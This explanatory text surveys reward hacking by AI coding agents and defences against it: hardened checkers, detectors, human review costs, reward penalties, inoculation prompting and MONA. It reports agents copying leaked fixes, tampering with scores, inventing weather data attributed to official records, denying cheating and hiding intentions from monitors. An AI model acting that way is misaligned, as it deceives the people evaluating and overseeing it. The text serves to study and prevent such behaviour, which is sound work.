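1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

An unusual but valid solution often fails several tests at once, so the tests' errors overlap in practice. Still, the total number of valid solutions wrongly rejected can only grow as tests are added.

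Suppose that comparing the whole file with a stored copy cuts the share of wrong repairs the shop's checker accepts from 25% to 10%, and the share of correct repairs it accepts from 90% to 70%. Youden's index drops from 0.65 to 0.60, so the stricter checker separates good work from bad slightly less well. It could also do harm in training, because any exploit that still passes every time now has a 30-point advantage over correct repairs, up from 10 points.

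Human repair takes time and can miss exploits. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on its second version, about 50 minutes for each task they repaired or removed, and Rajan still found exploits in it with a light attack.

### Building the checks in from the start

Multi-step SWE, which Klavis AI released in November 2026, combines most of these precautions. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 large programming jobs, and the agent starts each job from the code it wrote in the previous ones. Zeng, Liu and Lin based the instructions and the checker for each job on the same existing material, such as a language specification or the recorded behaviour of an older program, so a test is less likely to require something the agent could not have known. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and every job has a reference solution.

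Zeng, Liu and Lin run their checker in a separate environment and treat the agent's code as hostile. The checker rebuilds the program from source and runs it with no permission to read the expected results or write the score. If the build fails or some tests do not run, the job scores zero. They also attacked their early checkers. One attack changed the score from a background process, and another read the expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases. They turned each successful attack into a new check, then tested that check against the attack and the reference solution.

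Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8% of individual jobs but completed every job in 18.5% of its rollouts. Across all models, when an agent reported that a job was complete and mentioned no problem, the checker failed the job 57% of the time, so a checker that relied on such reports would accept many failed jobs. A single failed job also fails the whole chain, so wrong rejections add up. If the checker rejected 2% of correct jobs, a flawless agent would fail 15% of eight-job chains. The reference solutions show that each job is possible, but Zeng, Liu and Lin acknowledge that some checkers may still miss faults or reject valid work.

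Even a perfectly secure test suite covers only what tests can measure. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode around the broader question of whether a project's maintainer would merge a change (accept it into the project), as Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode*. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines held-out tests with criteria written by maintainers. These criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, cleanliness and the project's own conventions. A maintainer of the shop's code would presumably reject two hard-coded dates on sight, even if the code passed every test.

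Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) raises the standard for correctness, design and thoroughness. Its score is a weighted total of the criteria, but a change that fails any essential criterion gets zero. An agent can therefore earn partial credit, but not for tidy code that doesn't work.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
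| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 8 points to 22. Stricter grading may have exposed differences that the earlier version missed, but the tasks also became larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed. A fuller signal also requires more judgement, because running a program can't settle whether a change is well designed. The person or model making that judgement becomes part of the checker and, like any other part, needs testing on known good and bad work.

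## Which checks catch or discourage exploits once agents are running?

Even a hardened checker misses some exploits, so evaluators also look for them in finished runs. They can add held-out tests, check for edited files, question the agent or have another model read the record of the run. Developers who train on a checker's verdicts can also change the training so that exploits earn less reward or do less harm.

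### Three detectors on short programs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three automatic detectors on 154 hard contest-programming problems, where agents could read and edit most of the tests. The first detector used tests hidden from the agents, 30% of each problem's tests up to a maximum of ten. The second flagged changes to the test files. The third gave models the problem and the finished program to judge. People then reviewed whatever the detectors flagged.

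Three coding agents wrote 14 programs that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were exploits, and three were rough shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were legitimate attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Another three rough shortcuts also passed the held-out tests because the problem's original tests were poor.

The file alarm went off only for Google's Gemini CLI, which usually deleted the test script after its program passed. The programs were correct, so the alarm never caught an inflated score.

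The judging models did best. On the 145 problems with clear tests, GPT-5 missed no known exploit by OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code and raised one false alarm. Adding held-out tests helped very little. But there were only four known exploits on those problems, and a judge that misses a third of exploits would still catch all four about 20% of the time. People also didn't read most of the unflagged programs, so the count of misses could leave out an exploit that fooled every detector.

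On the nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, GPT-5 missed two exploits and raised two false alarms. Both misses involved an incorrect test, which the judge could not see. Gabor and colleagues still consider held-out tests useful as a cheap first filter, since on the clear problems no program that passed because of an exploit also passed the held-out tests.

### Why longer runs are harder to judge

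Judging models did far worse on TRACE, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent, and three software engineers checked them. Of the 517 conversations that remained, 268 contained a planted exploit.

The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro-F1 score of 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro-F1 averages how well a detector identifies exploits and how well it identifies clean runs. The paper sometimes describes these scores as the share of exploits caught, which is incorrect. With this mix of runs, calling every run clean would score 33%. A detector with no false alarms would score 45% by finding one exploit in eight, and 63% by finding about a third.

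Claude Opus 4.5 came close to that pattern. When it judged runs in isolation, every exploit it flagged was real, but it flagged very few. Comparing runs raised its score by 34 points, the largest gain of any model. All the models were better at identifying tampering with tests than misuse of tools or leaked information, where recognising the exploit depends on what the user wanted. They also tended to call a run clean if the user in the conversation had accepted the result, or if the agent had been open about its poor code.

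Several differences explain the gap between the two studies. An EvilGenie judge read a short program for a well-defined problem, and its instructions listed the exploits to look for. A TRACE detector read about 26 messages without a list of the 54 kinds of exploit, and TRACE had asked for exploits that were hard to spot. Because TRACE planted its exploits, it can count every one that a detector misses, whereas EvilGenie can count only those that some detector or reviewer noticed. Some TRACE categories, such as flooding code with comments, are also closer to poor workmanship than to passing a checker dishonestly. Real coding runs probably fall between these two setups. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench's judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

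### Reviewing every pass

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI reviewed 3,810 passing runs from five agent benchmarks. A program first searched each record for warning signs, such as visits to the project's history or to outside websites. A judging model then read every run, flagged or not, and classified the pass as legitimate, unearned or a violation. A second judge argued the opposite case. It tried to establish a violation in passes the first had found legitimate, without seeing that verdict, and tested the evidence for those the first had found unearned. Another model settled disagreements, which changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

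The process matched the human verdict in all 31 runs on which the two researchers agreed, but the eight disputed runs were presumably the hardest.

Some violations did not involve leaked code. When a weather service refused a request, one agent invented three temperatures, attributed them to official records and used one in its graded answer. In a programming game, another agent tried harmless variations of its program until the random numbers came out in its favour. By contrast, an agent that wrote seven working tests in the wrong file got an unearned pass but committed no violation.

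Violations were most common on SWE-bench Pro, mainly because agents copied fixes from the project's history. The table covers one attempt at each task sampled from that benchmark.

| Model | Tasks | Passes | Violations | Other unearned passes | Legitimate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |
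| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |

Fable 5.1 looks much worse than Fable 5 when all passes are counted, but it is well ahead when only legitimate passes are. The last column shouldn't replace the score, though, because Jain found in reruns that models can solve many of the same tasks when they have nothing to copy.

On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 committed violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four, so passing fewer exploitable tasks does not fully explain the newest models' low violation rates. But the runs did not all have the same access to project histories and the internet, so part of the improvement may come from leaks having been closed. On the other four benchmarks, which cover tool use, test writing, terminal work and professional tasks, no model committed violations on more than 13% of the tasks in the matched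 comparisons.

### Repairing a task that agents have exploited

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks. To test each repair, they replayed the recorded exploit, then had agents attempt the task from scratch and reviewed any new passes by the same standard.

On one SWE-bench Pro task, a repair blocked the recorded route to the protected material, so the old exploit failed when replayed. The replay did not reveal that a readable copy of a withheld test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers removed the copy, one of four more attempts passed legitimately, and none accessed the test.

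In a robot-modelling task, three models had downloaded the same description from different websites. Blocking one website would have left the others open, so the researchers cut off network access. Each model then tried the task three times. Fable 5 passed once and the others never did, so the task was still possible without the download, but much harder.

They did not recalculate any leaderboard after these repairs. They propose publishing the share of unearned passes alongside a benchmark's score, so that readers would know about a problem before the maintainers have fixed every task.

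### Asking the agent and reading its reasoning

Asking an agent whether it cheated would take much less work, but only an admission is useful evidence; a denial means little. When AISI asked models after its cybersecurity tests, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often said it was allowed, which may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

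The written reasoning was not dependable either. Models often wrote nothing about the cheating action, and Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely mentioned it. In other runs, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took that action. AISI could not examine the full reasoning of two of the five models it tested, and most outside evaluators have the same problem with commercial systems.

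*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) looks for exploits that a model's reasoning does not mention. Its method, confusingly also called TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at different points and checks whether the model can already give a passing answer. If it can do so very early, it may have used a shortcut. The method worked on mathematics and coding tasks, both when the prompt contained a loophole and when the reward model had one. But easy problems also need little reasoning, so an early pass justifies investigation but does not prove an exploit.

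A record may also show that an agent attempted an exploit but not whether it worked. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs, but the ordinary logs were almost never enough to determine whether an attempt had affected the reward. Many attempts relied on something the checker ignored. The study recommends inspecting the benchmark for exploitable features and recording what reaches the checker during each run.

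### What review costs

Suppose, as a constructed example, that an evaluator has 3,000 passing runs, 150 of which are exploits. A person needs 15 minutes to review a run and always judges it correctly. A judging model catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. For the last row, suppose also that the tasks with the largest score jumps account for 300 runs and 90 of the exploits.

| What people review | Runs | Hours | Exploits found |
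|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass | 3,000 | 750 | 150 |
| A random sample | 200 | 50 | About 10 |
| Passes flagged by the judging model | About 263 | 66 | About 120 |
| Passes behind suspicious score jumps | 300 | 75 | 90 |

The random sample finds the fewest exploits, but it is the only low-effort option that gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are. The judging model finds most exploits with little human effort, but running it costs extra. If it performed more like the detectors on TRACE and caught a third of exploits, it would find only 50.

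Watching for score jumps takes almost no effort until one appears. This is how Poolside noticed that its agent was copying repairs. The method works best when an exploit is new and spreads quickly, and it fails when the exploit spreads slowly or had already inflated earlier scores. A sensible plan is to have a model read every pass, to investigate unexplained jumps, and to have people check a random sample of unflagged passes. In the example, checking 100 of these passes would give about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one exploit the judging model had missed.

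AISI uses a model to monitor runs, and the rates The Decoder lists imply that the model flagged about 260 of 2,375, or roughly one in nine. AISI also reads transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes, and says this extra work slows it down.

### Penalising detected exploits

During training, a detector can also be used to lower the reward for exploits. Khalifa and colleagues returned to the arithmetic game in which a model can edit its own test, and used the model most prone to hacking, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to imitate the contaminated examples. They gave an honest pass a reward of 1, a failure 0 and an exploit 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A simple file comparison can detect every exploit in this game.

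GRPO's comparison within groups makes the size of the penalty important. In a constructed group with two honest passes, two exploits and four failures, the advantages are:

| Penalty | Honest pass | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 0.75 | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 |

Only the largest penalty discourages the exploit here. If the group instead contains one exploit and seven failures, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 with any of the three penalties, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A partial penalty therefore works only if the model also succeeds often enough without exploits. Removing the whole reward would avoid this, but the model would learn nothing from such a group.

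In the experiment, every penalty brought hacking below 20% of attempts, and larger penalties reduced it more. The rate of honest success recovered and kept improving. The benefit also carried over to ordinary programming tasks, where the share of passing programs that cheated fell as the penalty increased, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

Forbidding the exploit in the training prompt reduced hacking faster but damaged the model's real ability. Honest success levelled off near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one. The control run, in which the model never imitated the hacked examples, had the highest honest success. Removing those examples requires a reliable check, but it only has to be run once.

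Few real environments have a detector as accurate as a file comparison. Penalising what a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide its intentions while it keeps cheating, as Baker and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025).

A penalty can also use the model's internal activity. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers found a pattern of activity associated with shortcuts and reduced the advantage of rollouts in which it was strong. The hacking rate of a small model, Phi-4-mini, fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Its success rate on LeetCode problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, so it still failed most of them.

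### Permitting the exploit during training

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, then remove that instruction before using the model. The idea is that a model that has permission to exploit the checker is following instructions, so training should be less likely to strengthen other behaviour that the model associates with breaking rules.

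MacDiarmid and colleagues tested inoculation in Anthropic's production coding environments. A one-line change to the prompt reduced the model's wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still exploited the checker in more than 99% of attempts. Preventing the exploits during training and using more varied safety training also reduced the wider misbehaviour. Inoculation is therefore most useful when a developer suspects that a checker has flaws but cannot find them all.

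Khalifa and colleagues instead measured whether the hacking itself would stop. Their training prompt described the exact loophole, and two Qwen models exploited it in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the description, the hacking almost disappeared. But honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered, presumably because rollouts that exploit the test give the model little practice at arithmetic.

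A model trained this way can still use the exploit, and something in a later prompt could trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide wider misbehaviour that appears only when something in the context triggers it. An evaluator should therefore test an inoculated model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training prompt.

### Correcting for noisy rewards

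If a developer knows how often the checker errs, the training algorithm can allow for it. One method uses the same formula as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

corrected reward = (r − false-positive rate) / J

The online shop's checker passes 90% of correct repairs and has a false-positive rate of 25%, so J, the difference between the two, is 0.65. The correction changes the reward for a pass to 1.15 and the reward for a failure to −0.38, so that correct repairs average 1 and wrong repairs average 0. Gupta and Joshi explain that the correction has to come after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, because that step would otherwise cancel it.

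A second method needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small judging model. In a test where the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the score was 31.2 with this method and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points in one set of experiments and up to 6.7 in another.

These corrections assume that the checker treats all wrong answers alike. When the answer key contained mistakes that the model tended to make, the second method failed even with the true error rates. Neither method has been tested against an exploit. With the shop's numbers, the first would probably fail, because an exploit that always passes would earn 1.15 every time, more than the average of 1 for a correct repair.

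Researchers in another study in the survey dealt with exploits more directly, by retraining a judging model on the empty answers that had fooled it. Average false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. But a new search found other empty answers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Approving one step at a time

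Some exploits take several steps to set up. Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the reward that follows, so the agent can learn to write tests that almost any code would pass.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step looks for the future. Earlier steps get no credit for later success, so the agent gains nothing by writing easy tests unless the overseer approves of them at the time.

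In experiments with test writing, loan decisions and a simulated camera, ordinary training produced multi-step exploits, while MONA avoided them without anyone having to detect them first. MONA does not prevent exploits that are carried out and rewarded within a single step, as in the arithmetic game. It also limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. If the shop's agent began by tracing the date routine that the invoices also use, and the overseer saw no point in this, the agent would get no credit for that step even if it led to the full repair.
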